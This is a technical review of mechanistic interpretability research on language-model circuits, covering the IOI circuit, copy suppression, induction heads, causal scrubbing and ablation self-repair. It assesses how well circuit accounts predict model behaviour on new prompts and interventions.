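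In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads contribute a signal at "Kelly" that the language model described as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6, an S-Inhibition Head, writes a matching signal at the last token, and head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". In an ABBA prompt, the correct name comes first, so a signal for the second item can't identify it. Head 9.9 instead relies on more general structural cues, such as a word that mirrors an earlier element.

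The three-step algorithm finds the right name only by eliminating the other. In BABA prompts, however, the right name seems to carry a positive mark of its own, which suggests new predictions. Changing the opening to "Jack went to the garden with Kelly" should weaken the mark, because the names no longer form a parallel pair. Repeating Kelly later in the prompt should leave the mark on the first "Kelly" unchanged, because later words can't affect earlier positions. The model might therefore handle a repeated indirect object better in BABA prompts than in ABBA prompts.

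Tests like these would also check the descriptions, which so far rest on the judgement of language models. In a sample of 13,406 signals from GPT-2 small, 63% had a description that fitted the signal's strongest examples reliably better than it fitted random text. The circuits come only from prompts that the model got right, so they don't show which signals change when it makes a mistake.

Sensitivity to name order isn't universal either. In Pythia-160M, circuits group by surface wording, such as whether a sentence begins with "While" or "Then". An account of Pythia-160M based on a few sentence frames would therefore be less likely to hold for other frames than a similar account of GPT-2 small that covered both name orders.

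The same difference between heads and signals appears when prompts are translated. mGPT, a multilingual model, uses many of the same components for IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals between those components are specific to one language. Circuits for more closely related languages were more alike. The distance between circuits correlated with differences in syntax (0.83) and with distance in the languages' family tree (0.88), though four languages provide only six pairs to compare.

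### When a circuit is more accurate than the model

A circuit also outperforms the model on unfamiliar prompts in at least one case besides S2 Hacking. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) tried to make circuits less dependent on the particular examples used to find them. Their procedure deletes examples at random, runs the circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a connection only if a large enough share of the runs select it. The resulting circuit is guaranteed not to change if a limited number of examples are added, removed or replaced.

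The guarantee covers changes to the data used in the search. It does not cover the circuit's behaviour on new prompts, which Anani and colleagues tested separately. For GPT-2 small, they compared the full model with an ordinary EAP-IG circuit and a certified one on prompts that differed from those in the search.

| Shifted prompts | Full model | EAP-IG circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
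| IOI | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| IOI-Hard | 79% | 85% | 91% |
| Greater-than | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Anani and colleagues treat the higher accuracy as better generalisation, but for predicting GPT-2 small it is a bigger discrepancy between circuit and model. On the shifted IOI-Hard prompts, the model is wrong 21% of the time and the certified circuit 9%, so the circuit could reproduce at most 43% of the model's errors. The ordinary circuit is wrong 15% of the time, so it could reproduce up to 71%. The comparison also favours the circuits because the table gives each circuit's accuracy at its best-scoring size.

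Their image experiments are a more extreme case. On ImageNet-A, a difficult set of photographs, the full ResNet-101 classifier was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. But the researchers derived each circuit from pictures of one class and tested it only on that class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on this test, much as "always IO" does on ordinary IOI prompts. So 94% accuracy doesn't show that the circuits capture how the classifier recognizes anything, and they clearly don't reproduce its failures.

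The greater-than circuit, which completes date ranges, does better. On the shifted prompts, the certified version matched the model's perfect accuracy with 0.8% of the connections. Here, the circuit's high accuracy implies agreement with the model, because the model was also right. The result doesn't show what the circuit would do on prompts that the model gets wrong.

These results fit a 2024 finding by Friedman and colleagues, cited by Anani and colleagues, that a simplified version of a model can match the original on familiar data and diverge from it elsewhere. An explanation based on the simplified version can therefore look faithful until someone tests it on different data. An extracted circuit is a simplified model, so its agreement with the full model on one set of templates is only limited evidence that the two will agree on others.

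### Predicting failures from a bracket-counting circuit

A circuit can also help people predict failures before they run the model. The clearest example comes from a different kind of network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand non-zero in the sparsest models. Each component then connects to only a few others, which makes the circuits much smaller and easier to follow.

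One of these circuits decides how to close a list. A flat list needs one closing bracket, while a list at the end of another list needs two. Gao and colleagues describe three stages:

1. The model marks every opening bracket.
2. An attention head in layer 2 averages these marks over all the tokens so far. The model uses the result as a measure of how deeply the list is nested.
3. A head in layer 4 compares this measure with a threshold. Above the threshold, the model closes the list with two brackets.

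The weakness is in the second stage, which takes an average instead of a count. If b of the n tokens so far are opening brackets, the measure is proportional to b/n, so it depends on the length of the text as well as on the nesting.

Gao and colleagues used this to predict two ways to make the model fail, and both worked. An unmatched opening bracket in a code comment raises b, so they expected the model to close a flat list with two brackets. Making a nested list very long raises n, so they expected the model to close it with only one.

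Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 opening brackets among 10 tokens gives 0.2, and the model correctly closes it with two brackets. If the list grows to 20 tokens with the same 2 opening brackets, the measure falls to 0.1 and the model wrongly uses only one. A flat list with 1 opening bracket among 10 tokens also gives 0.1, and the model correctly uses one. An extra opening bracket in a comment raises the measure to 2 among 11, or about 0.18, and the model wrongly uses two.

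These predictions are more specific than the one about repeated names, because the circuit implies a particular wrong answer in each case and a reason for it. The long-list attack worked on the whole model, not just on the extracted circuit, so an artefact like S2 Hacking can't explain it. The errors also followed the strength of the signal that represents nesting depth, so the intermediate step behaved as described. The account yields a prediction for every input, because an average can be computed for any text, whereas the rule "remove the repeated name" gives no clear result when both names are repeated.

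However, the description omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, and Gao and colleagues say they are only "reasonably confident" in it for the prompts they studied. They think full confidence in their circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter kind of replacement test.

Two successful attacks also don't measure whether knowing the circuit improves prediction. Long inputs are an obvious thing to try on a small model, so people who hadn't seen the circuit might have guessed that long lists would cause errors.

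The long-list attack also worked on ordinary dense models of similar ability. Perhaps those models average over the context in the same way. But small models may lose track of long lists for several reasons, in which case the successful prediction is weaker evidence for the account of this circuit.

Combining the two attacks would give a prediction that is harder to guess. If a nested list is slightly too long for the model to answer correctly, adding an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and restore the correct answer. With 3 opening brackets instead of 2, the list should be able to grow about one and a half times as long before the model fails. Someone who didn't know the circuit would probably expect the stray bracket to make the model do worse.

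## Do circuit accounts hold on naturally occurring text?

Accounts of single attention heads hold up fairly well on naturally occurring text, at least in the few cases researchers have studied closely. Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole IOI circuit on sentences from a corpus, so it is unknown whether the IOI account holds up too. Wang and colleagues label two of their prompt sets "natural sentence", but these are the generated prompts with an extra mention of one name.

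### What a corpus changes

The IOI circuit consists of heads at particular positions, such as the subject's second mention. In a template the experimenter knows where those positions are, but in a newspaper article someone has to find and mark them. Mean ablation is also harder, because there are no other sentences from the same template to average over. An experimenter could instead write a three-name version of each passage and use resample ablation, as long as the new names had as many tokens as the old ones.

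A head's apparent role can also depend on position. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) classified the heads of a 124-million-parameter model by where they attend from the last token of a sequence, then checked four earlier positions. Of the 23 heads labelled as attending to the current or previous token, 18 kept their label at every position.

In ordinary text, several mechanisms can produce the same answer. Suppose a story contains "Ann handed the letter to Mary" and later "John handed the letter to". GPT-2 small may predict "Mary" because "Mary" followed the same words earlier, not because it has eliminated "John". A correct prediction would then not be evidence for the IOI circuit.

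The three-step algorithm also has trouble with longer passages because it rules out every repeated name. Stories repeat the names of their main characters, who are the people most likely to receive something next.

The task may also be rare. Most uses of "to" in web text are followed by something other than a name, but the heads in the circuit run at every token, so most of what they do must be something other than IOI.

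Suppose an account says that a head does B in situation A. A corpus test of it can have three results:

- The account fails if the head doesn't do B in situation A.
- The account is true but narrow if the head does B there, but situation A covers little of the text on which the head matters.
- The account holds if the head does B and situation A covers most of that text.

Telling these apart takes two measurements: how often the description is right where it applies, and how much of the head's effect it covers.

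In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues documented a failure of the first kind, which they called an interpretability illusion. They found that the passages that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, a language model from Google, could suggest one simple meaning in one dataset and a different one in another. An explanation written from the first dataset would then give wrong predictions on the second.

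### From "Negative Name Mover" to copy suppression

Partly because of results like this, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) set out in *Copy Suppression* to explain what one head does across GPT-2 small's whole training distribution. They studied head 10.7, one of the two Negative Name Movers in the IOI account, on OpenWebText, a public recreation of the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

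Their account has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that has already appeared in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier appearance of that token.
3. The head lowers that token's logit.

After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves "war" as the model's answer. In an IOI sentence the Name Movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the answer.

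The Negative Name Mover and copy suppression accounts of head 10.7 agree on IOI sentences but differ elsewhere. One passage in the corpus contains "successfully stopped cocaine and", where the next word is "alcohol" but earlier layers predict "cocaine". The Negative Name Mover account gives no reason to expect the head to do anything here, while the copy suppression account correctly implies that it lowers the prediction of "cocaine".

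McDougall and colleagues also compared how strongly heads reduce the prediction of the correct name in IOI sentences with how strongly they reduce the prediction of the expected next token in a repeated sequence of random tokens. Head 10.7 ranked first in GPT-2 small on both measures, even though the random sequences have no task or grammar. The IOI label was therefore accurate for the templates but too narrow, because names were the only tokens in those sentences that would trigger suppression by the head.

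The new account also partly explains why ablating the Name Movers does less damage than expected in the IOI results, because the negative heads have nothing to suppress when nothing predicts "Mary". McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the model's recovery to heads 10.7 and 11.10.

### Evidence from the weights and from web text

The first tests used the model's weights, so they didn't depend on any sample of text. McDougall and colleagues calculated, for every token in the vocabulary, how head 10.7 would change the logits if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. The exceptions were often function words, such as "of" and "the".

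They then calculated which token the head would attend to if earlier layers predicted a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token itself. This calculation leaves out the rest of the context, and later tests showed that this context matters.

On OpenWebText, the head behaved much as the weights suggested. When it put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2% of cases. McDougall and colleagues also sampled completions from the 5% where the head most improved the model's predictions. They counted a completion as copy suppression if one of the ten tokens that earlier layers predicted most strongly had appeared in the text, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was one of the ten it suppressed most. Four fifths of the sample met these conditions. The sample includes only cases where the head helped,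 so it can't show what the head does when it makes predictions worse.

On the corpus, the head also showed a looser form of the behaviour, which the IOI templates couldn't have revealed. In 42% of the cases with high attention, the attended token ranked second to tenth among the most suppressed tokens. The top-ranked token was usually another form of the same word, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". McDougall and colleagues therefore suggest that the head suppresses both the word it attends to and related words.

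### What the 76.9% measures

McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression explains 76.9% of head 10.7's effect on OpenWebText. To measure this, they removed everything from the head's direct contribution to the logits except what their account describes. They kept the output from only the 5% of earlier tokens that the preceding layers predicted most strongly as the next token, and from each of those, only the part that lowers the token's own logit.

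They compared this with replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its average:

share explained = 1 − D(keeping copy suppression) / D(keeping nothing)

D is the average KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and the ablated model's. The share is 100% if the reduced head leaves the predictions unchanged, and 0% if it does as much damage as removing the contribution altogether. A result of 76.9% means the reduced head did 23.1% as much damage as full removal.

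Other ways of measuring the share, several of them in the paper's appendices, give quite different figures:

| What the experimenters restricted or measured | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Attention and output, by KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Output only | 81.1% |
| Attention only | 95.2% |
| Both, on the 1% of completions where the head matters most | 88.1% |
| Both, by net change in loss | 82% |
| Both, by absolute change in loss | 45% |
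| Attention recalculated from the predicted token alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted corrections | 61% |

Loss is the penalty for giving the real next token a low probability. Head 10.7 increases the loss almost as often as it reduces it, and these opposite effects cancel in a net figure. In an invented example, removing the head changes the loss by +0.30 on one completion and −0.20 on another, while keeping only copy suppression changes it by +0.10 and −0.08. The net change falls from 0.10 to 0.02, so copy suppression seems to explain 80% of the head's effect. The absolute changes fall from a total of 0.50 to 0.18, a reduction of 64%. The absolute figure is more relevant to predicting what the head does on a particular passage, and for head 10.7 it is 45%.

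The 76.9% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. McDougall and colleagues applied two versions of the procedure to other heads in the last three layers, one of which also kept outputs that raise the attended token's logit. Many of these heads scored above 50%, although head 10.7 scored highest. A head that doesn't suppress copies can therefore score fairly high, perhaps because keeping any plausible part of its output preserves much of its effect. Against a baseline of 50%, a score of 76.9% would cover about 54% of what the baseline leaves unexplained.

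The account is weakest at explaining where the head attends. In a stricter test, the researchers recalculated the attention to each earlier token using only how strongly the model was predicting that token. This preserved 25% of the head's effect. The share rose to 61% when they allowed for related words and fitted two numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In 39 of the 57 worst failures from a sample of 6,000, the head attended most to a capitalized word. Names are also capitalized, and the researchers found that on IOI prompts, head 10.7's attention to the right name depends on more than the prediction of that name.

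McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say precisely when copy suppression occurs or how strong it will be. A reader of their account can predict which token head 10.7 will push down, but not by how much. They also studied and scored the head on the same corpus, so the 76.9% mainly measures coverage, not the success of predictions fixed in advance. By that measure, copy suppression accounts for most of the head's effect.

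Wang and colleagues guessed that the Negative Name Movers help the model hedge its predictions. On web text, removing head 10.7's direct contribution turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, which fits the guess. McDougall and colleagues warn that the head's influence on confidence may be a side effect. The head may have formed to stop earlier layers from copying words naively, or to cancel a tendency to repeat the current token that arises because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens and to score them.

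*Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al.) later made a similar correction to another label. Some heads seem to promote facts when the prompt contains a false statement. According to the paper, these heads suppress copying in general, so strengthening them can also suppress a correct fact. The label "promotes facts" therefore fits prompts in which the text to be copied is false, but gives the wrong prediction when that text is true.

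### Induction heads

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If the text contains A B and later A again, the head attends to B and raises its logit. Olsson and colleagues (2022) reported that some induction heads also match looser patterns, in which the later tokens resemble the earlier ones but aren't identical. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a still looser kind, which attends to the subject of a relation, such as a grammatical dependency or a fact, and raises the logit of its object. Exact copying therefore describes induction heads well on random tokens, but some of them do more on natural text.

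In the IOI circuit, the output of the Induction Heads serves as a pointer to the repeated name rather than as a prediction of the next token. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how this happens. The label "induction head" correctly describes the heads' attention, but not what the rest of the model does with their output.

Xu tested whether induction heads found on artificial sequences matter on real text. He generated 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B appears once and A appears again at the end. He then selected the heads that attended to B at least 50 times as much as to an average position. OLMoE, an open model that uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, had four such heads.

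On OpenWebText, ablating these four heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much, and the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much, as ablating randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Heads selected in the same way in Pythia-410M also mattered on natural text, though Xu doesn't report how much. The account therefore correctly predicted which heads would matter on text that wasn't used to find them.

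How large a success it is remains unclear:

- Xu tested only positions where the next token had already appeared in the text. The result therefore shows that the heads help when copying could work, not how often they matter in ordinary text.
- This condition is looser than the induction pattern. A second "the" meets it even if the preceding words are different.
- The figures are ratios. A 7.5-fold difference could mean a drop of 15 points compared with 2, or 0.75 compared with 0.1.
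- On the artificial sequences themselves, the ratio was only 1.4. Ablating the four heads reduced OLMoE's accuracy from 4.8% to zero, but ablating the random heads also reduced it, to 1.3%. Xu suggests that the random heads came from layers with many other heads that contribute to induction.

The comparison may also depend on which random heads Xu drew, since he normally used one draw per test. When he repeated a related test with a larger set of heads in OLMoE, accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 15.6% across eight further draws.

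Xu's results also show that labeling a head by its strongest attention pattern can miss its other functions. Head 14 of layer 11 in Pythia-410M gets its label because it attends mainly to the first token of the text, but it also attends strongly to the induction position. Someone relying on the label would have predicted that ablating this head alone would change little, but doing so halved the model's performance on the artificial sequences.

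Labels from different papers aren't always comparable. Xu's induction score measures attention to the token after the earlier copy. Makou and colleagues' score of the same name measures attention to the earlier copy itself, because in their task the token after it is also the answer, and they measure attention to the answer separately. They assign every role from attention on the task's own inputs, reasoning that a head's role depends on the kind of text. This makes their labels more accurate for that task, but the labels imply little about other text until someone measures the heads on that text.

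### What the other IOI heads do elsewhere

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the IOI circuit in a larger GPT-2 model and presented evidence that findings about particular heads carry over to other tasks.

Their later paper, *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), looks more closely at the S-Inhibition Heads. They broke each head's weights into 64 simple parts and looked for those that communicate most strongly with Name Mover 9.9. In head 8.10, one part accounted for most of this communication. On 200 IOI prompts, they replaced the head's output with that part alone, at different strengths. Scaling it in one direction shifted head 9.9's attention away from the first name, and scaling it in the other shifted attention away from the second, whatever the names were.

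The signal therefore means roughly "avoid the item in this position", and it isn't specific to subjects or even to names. The same mechanism affects how well GPT-2 small recalls an item from a list, where many items crowd into a small range of signals and the model confuses them. Adjusting the mechanism often improved accuracy on this task by more than 20%.

As with head 10.7, the IOI label describes one use of a more general mechanism. The evidence is weaker here because the IOI sentences and the lists are both artificial prompts. Results on these prompts show that the label is too narrow, but not how much of these heads' effect on web text the broader description covers.

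### Tracing a prediction without a template

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid the need for aligned sentences by tracing one prediction at a time. Their method starts from the vector that produces the prediction and works back through the layers, keeping only the contributions that matter. The importance of a contribution z to the running sum y in the residual stream depends on how close the two are:

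proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

importance(z, y) = proximity(z, y) / total proximity of all contributions to y

Here ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose y = (4, 2) is the sum of the contributions (3, 2) and (1, 0), so ‖y‖ = 6. The first contribution is at a distance of 1 from y, so its proximity is 6 − 1 = 5. The second is at a distance of 5, so its proximity is 6 − 5 = 1. Their importances are 5/6 and 1/6.

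A trace needs only one run of the model. On 50 IOI examples, Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds, compared with about 8 minutes for ACDC. It found most of the published IOI heads in GPT-2 small, and several others that were active on nearly every prompt. Those extra heads disappeared when the researchers subtracted the results for three-name sentences. The Previous Token Heads were important for both kinds of sentence, so they probably record the preceding token whether or not it is the subject.

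The subtraction requires someone to choose what to subtract, which is a problem the method was meant to avoid. For the greater-than task, Ferrando and Voita first compared ordinary prompts with prompts whose starting year ended in 01, as in the original study. The same heads were important for both, since prompts with a starting year ending in 01 also call for a later year. When the starting year ended in 00, the greater-than heads were less important. A passage from a corpus has no obvious contrast, so what counts as specific to the task depends on the sentence the experimenter writes for comparison.

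Position-aware circuit discovery, developed in 2025, groups tokens by their role in the sentence instead of their position in the sequence, so that passages of different lengths can share one circuit. A person or a language model still has to define the roles.

Ferrando and Voita traced predictions on real text, but in Meta's much larger Llama 2-7B, so their results don't show what GPT-2 small's IOI heads do on such text. On 1,000 sentences from C4, a corpus of web pages, almost all the heads that attend to the previous token were by far the most important in their layers. Previous-token heads clearly aren't a product of artificial prompts. Importance here measures how much a head contributes to a sum, and the researchers didn't ablate the heads to see whether the predictions would change.

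Other heads in Llama 2 were far more specialized. Some that mattered most for addition problems were among the least important on C4. A test on web text alone would make these heads appear to do almost nothing, even if the account of how they add were completely correct.

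## Can a circuit account predict what an ablation will do?

A circuit account can often predict which way an ablation will push the model's output, but rarely how far. Predictions of size fail mainly because ablating one part changes what the rest of the network does, and most accounts don't describe those changes. Predictions of direction sometimes fail too, especially when a reader applies an account of one model to another.

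### Finding parts and testing claims

To find a circuit, researchers ablate many parts of the model, by disabling or patching them, and keep those that matter. To test an account of a circuit, they write down what a new ablation will do, including the sign and size of its effect, before running it. Only the test is a held-out prediction. If researchers included a head in the circuit because of an ablation's result, they can't also use that result to confirm that the head belongs there.

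In their IOI account, Wang and colleagues knocked out the regular Name Movers and classed the heads that then pushed towards the right name as Backup Name Movers. Because they defined the class from this result, the fact that these heads take over isn't a successful prediction of the account. A fair test would use the account to predict the effect of a new ablation, such as removing only head 9.9, or removing the Name Movers on prompts that mention Mary twice.

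The method that found the Name Movers also measures something different from a plain ablation. Path patching freezes every head except the patched one, so the others can't react. This gives the patched head's direct effect. In a plain ablation, everything downstream recomputes:

total effect = direct effect + effect of later components' reactions

An account built from direct effects can be right about all of them and still predict the total badly.

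### What happened without the Name Movers

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers, the logit difference, which measures the model's preference for "Mary", fell by only 5%, or about 0.18. Someone who knew only the main steps of the account would have expected that preference to collapse, and would have been much further off than someone who had never seen the account and guessed "little change".

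Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the model with the Name Movers ablated. Several heads that had contributed only slightly to the right answer were now the main contributors. The Negative Name Movers opposed the right answer less, and one of them, head 10.7, now supported it. Copy suppression explains part of the change in the negative heads, because they have less to suppress once the Name Movers are gone.

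Wang and colleagues suggest that networks develop backup components because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network and so rewards redundancy. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* found similar compensation in models trained without it.

The completeness test can reveal missing backups because, in effect, it uses the extracted circuit to predict what ablations will do to the full model. For example, the naive circuit includes the Name Movers but no backups. Ablating the Name Movers leaves the full model with about 95% of its lead, but leaves the naive circuit with no heads for copying names.

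The full circuit includes the backup heads, but for some combinations of ablated heads its prediction is still wrong by nearly the model's whole logit difference. These errors occur even though a computer can run the circuit to calculate an exact prediction. A reader who has only the prose description has less information for predicting what an ablation will do.

### Do backups switch on?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that compensating parts counteract the ablated part all the time, and that the ablation only removes what they were counteracting. The name "Backup Name Mover" suggests instead a part that stays idle until it is needed.

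The paper places every ablation on a scale, λ. At λ = 1 the ablated component has its normal value, and at λ = −1 it has its value on a partner prompt with the opposite answer. The midpoint, λ = 0, carries no information about which answer is right. Zero, mean and resample ablation all land somewhere on this scale, often at a different point for each prompt. According to the paper, the contribution E of a later component to the right answer follows a straight line:

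E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the ablated signal, and γ is a constant measuring how strongly the later component responds to that signal. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight.

Suppose a head has own = 0.3 and γ = −0.3 (invented numbers). In the intact model, its contribution is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so it appears to do nothing. At λ = 0 it contributes 0.3, and at λ = −1 it contributes 0.6. An experimenter who compared the intact model with only one ablation would think a backup had switched on, although the head followed the same rule throughout.

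The two descriptions imply different results for partial ablations. If the experimenter removes half of the signal, a counterweight should supply half of the compensation, while a true backup should do nothing until the amount removed reaches some threshold.

The main experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true. The researchers fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at λ = ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of the component's range. Of 81 components downstream of the ablated neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the ablated signal. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

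These held-out predictions give the size of an ablation's effect, which the IOI account doesn't. They are fairly easy because the held-out points lie between the fitted points, where any smooth curve would do well. The line doesn't hold beyond λ = −1, where the response levels off. It also can't predict anything until someone has run several ablations to fit it.

The model's weights give a rough prediction of an ablation's effects before it is run. The paper measured how closely the ablated neuron's output lines up with what each later component reads. This measure ranked the components by the strength of their response reasonably well, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, but it can't distinguish components that counteract the signal from those that reinforce it.

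Researchers disagree about how general the rule is. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* calls their study the most systematic so far. The new evidence comes mostly from components chosen because their output favours or suppresses words for "true" or "false", so it doesn't settle what the rest of a network does. The IOI account should replace "takes over if the Name Movers are out of action" with a number for each head.

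### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

Most ablations test whether a component matters, but causal scrubbing tests a claim about what the component does. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that an account implies which activations are interchangeable. For example, if a component only detects whether a number is even, its activation on 4 should work just as well when the input is 8 (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*).

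The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the account as a small graph in which each node stands for one thing the model is said to compute. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the full hypothesis as this graph, the model's own graph, and a mapping between the two.
2. Choose a prompt. Wherever the account says that a connection doesn't matter, replace the activation with one from a random prompt.
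3. Wherever a connection does matter, replace the activation with one from another prompt on which the corresponding node has the same value.
4. Do the same for the inputs to those components, working back to the start of the network.
5. Measure how much of the model's performance survives.

A common score is the share of the loss recovered:

share recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model's loss)

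The baseline is a version of the model with the relevant information scrambled. If the model's loss is 3.0, the baseline's is 5.0 and the scrubbed model's is 3.5, the account recovers 75%. (These numbers are invented.)

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection, including those inside the circuit. The account therefore scores worse if a head relies on information that its label leaves out. Running an extracted circuit would not detect that reliance, because it only tests whether the circuit produces the right answer.

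Wang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of the same kind. They thought that the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads pass on the position of the first "John" but not the name itself. If so, it should be possible to swap in the heads' outputs from a sentence with different names in the same places without changing the result. Consistent with the account, this swap reduced performance less than 8% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did, while swapping in outputs from sentences that changed the position signal reduced it at least 88% as much.

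The same claim would be only mostly right for the S-Inhibition Heads, which carry the name as well as the position.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. The researchers thought that 11 of its channels track where the cheese is. Replacing these channels' activations with ones from another maze barely changed the network's behaviour when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, but changed it significantly when the cheese was elsewhere.

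Both experiments include swaps that should matter as well as swaps that shouldn't. The swaps that should matter are important because a vague account can pass a test made up only of harmless ones. If, according to an account, a head depends on every detail of the prompt, the only permitted swap is with an identical prompt. Nothing changes, so the account gets a perfect score even though a reader learns nothing from it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of the three formal tests it compares.

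Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies the method to a small language model that continues repeated text and to another network that checks whether parentheses balance. The researchers used it to refine their account of each network. For an induction head, one could start with the simplest account, that the head's output depends only on the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Replacing that output with the head's output from another passage, where the same token followed an earlier copy of that passage's current token, should then not lower performance. If the head also responds to words that resemble the current one, as some induction heads do, the swap will lower performance and the account will need a looser definition of "copy".

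The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* explains that the method treats every path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a signal can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths before counting the MLPs. ACDC, the search method from that paper, keeps the computation manageable by testing only whether each connection matters, so it can't check what information the connection carries.

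### Using the IOI account to repair another task

The IOI account has also helped researchers choose a successful intervention on a different task. Merullo and colleagues studied Colored Objects, in which a prompt lists three items, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three.

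Merullo and colleagues found that 25 of the 32 most important heads for Colored Objects were also among the most important for IOI. The main difference was how the model selects what to copy. In IOI, the inhibition heads (called S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small) pass the mover heads information about which name not to copy. In Colored Objects, what the paper calls content gatherer heads pass them information about which object the question is about.

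If the mover heads depend on that information, blocking attention to the relevant words in the question should leave them choosing at random among the three colours, which would reduce accuracy to about 33%. Accuracy fell to 35%. The description made a numerical prediction possible because it implied what the model would do without the information, not just that it would do worse.

The inhibition heads were also active in Colored Objects, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of targeting the wrong ones. The IOI account implies that a signal aimed at the wrong colours would direct the mover heads to the right one. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more like the IOI circuit, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

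The size of the improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because aiming the signal at the wrong colours requires knowing which colours are wrong, so the intervention supplies much of the answer. The changes in the later heads are better evidence. These heads changed in the specific ways predicted from their interactions in the IOI circuit, which suggests that inhibition heads and mover heads interact similarly in both tasks.

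The same study shows how a prediction can get the sign of an ablation's effect wrong. In GPT-2 small, the Negative Name Movers lower the logit of the right name, so ablating them should improve performance. GPT-2 Medium also has a negative mover head, but it attends to the repeated name and lowers the logit of the wrong answer, and it contributes more to the logit difference than any other head. Someone who relied on the GPT-2 small account would therefore wrongly expect ablating this head to improve performance.

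### Models that learn to predict interventions

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict the effects of interventions, instead of relying on a person with a circuit diagram. In one task, they ran Qwen3-8B on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced part of its internal state with the corresponding part from "Rome is the capital of". A second model, the explainer, received the original sentence, the inserted activation and the location where it was inserted, and had to predict whether Qwen's answer would change and, if so, to what.

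The other task changed the input. The researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer had to predict what Qwen would answer without the hint.

They compared three explainers: a copy of Qwen trained on the task, a trained Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen without that training. The table gives the percentage of completely correct predictions and the F1 score, out of 100, for predicting whether the answer would change.

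| Explainer | Internal patch: exact | Internal patch: changed or not | Hint removed: exact | Hint removed: changed or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen | 64.0 | 80.2 | 83.4 | 87.0 |
| Trained Llama | 54.1 | 73.9 | 58.1 | 70.5 |
| Untrained Qwen | 5.0 | 24.4 | 8.9 | 44.4 |

Most of the gain in predicting the effects of internal patches comes from training, and having a model predict its own behavior adds about ten points. The untrained model is a weak baseline, since it did worse than a coin flip at predicting whether a patch changed the answer. But about half of the patches at each position and group of layers changed the answer, so a rule such as "early patches usually matter" would not have helped.

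The scores show that intervention outcomes are fairly predictable even without a written account of the mechanism. These scores could therefore serve as a benchmark for circuit accounts. If a reader using a circuit account correctly predicted fewer than 64% of these outcomes, the account would be missing much of the information a trained predictor can use.

Written explanations have done much worse. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's descriptions of neurons scored highly at predicting activations but were little help in choosing which neurons to intervene on.

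### Does ablating a circuit harm its own task in particular?

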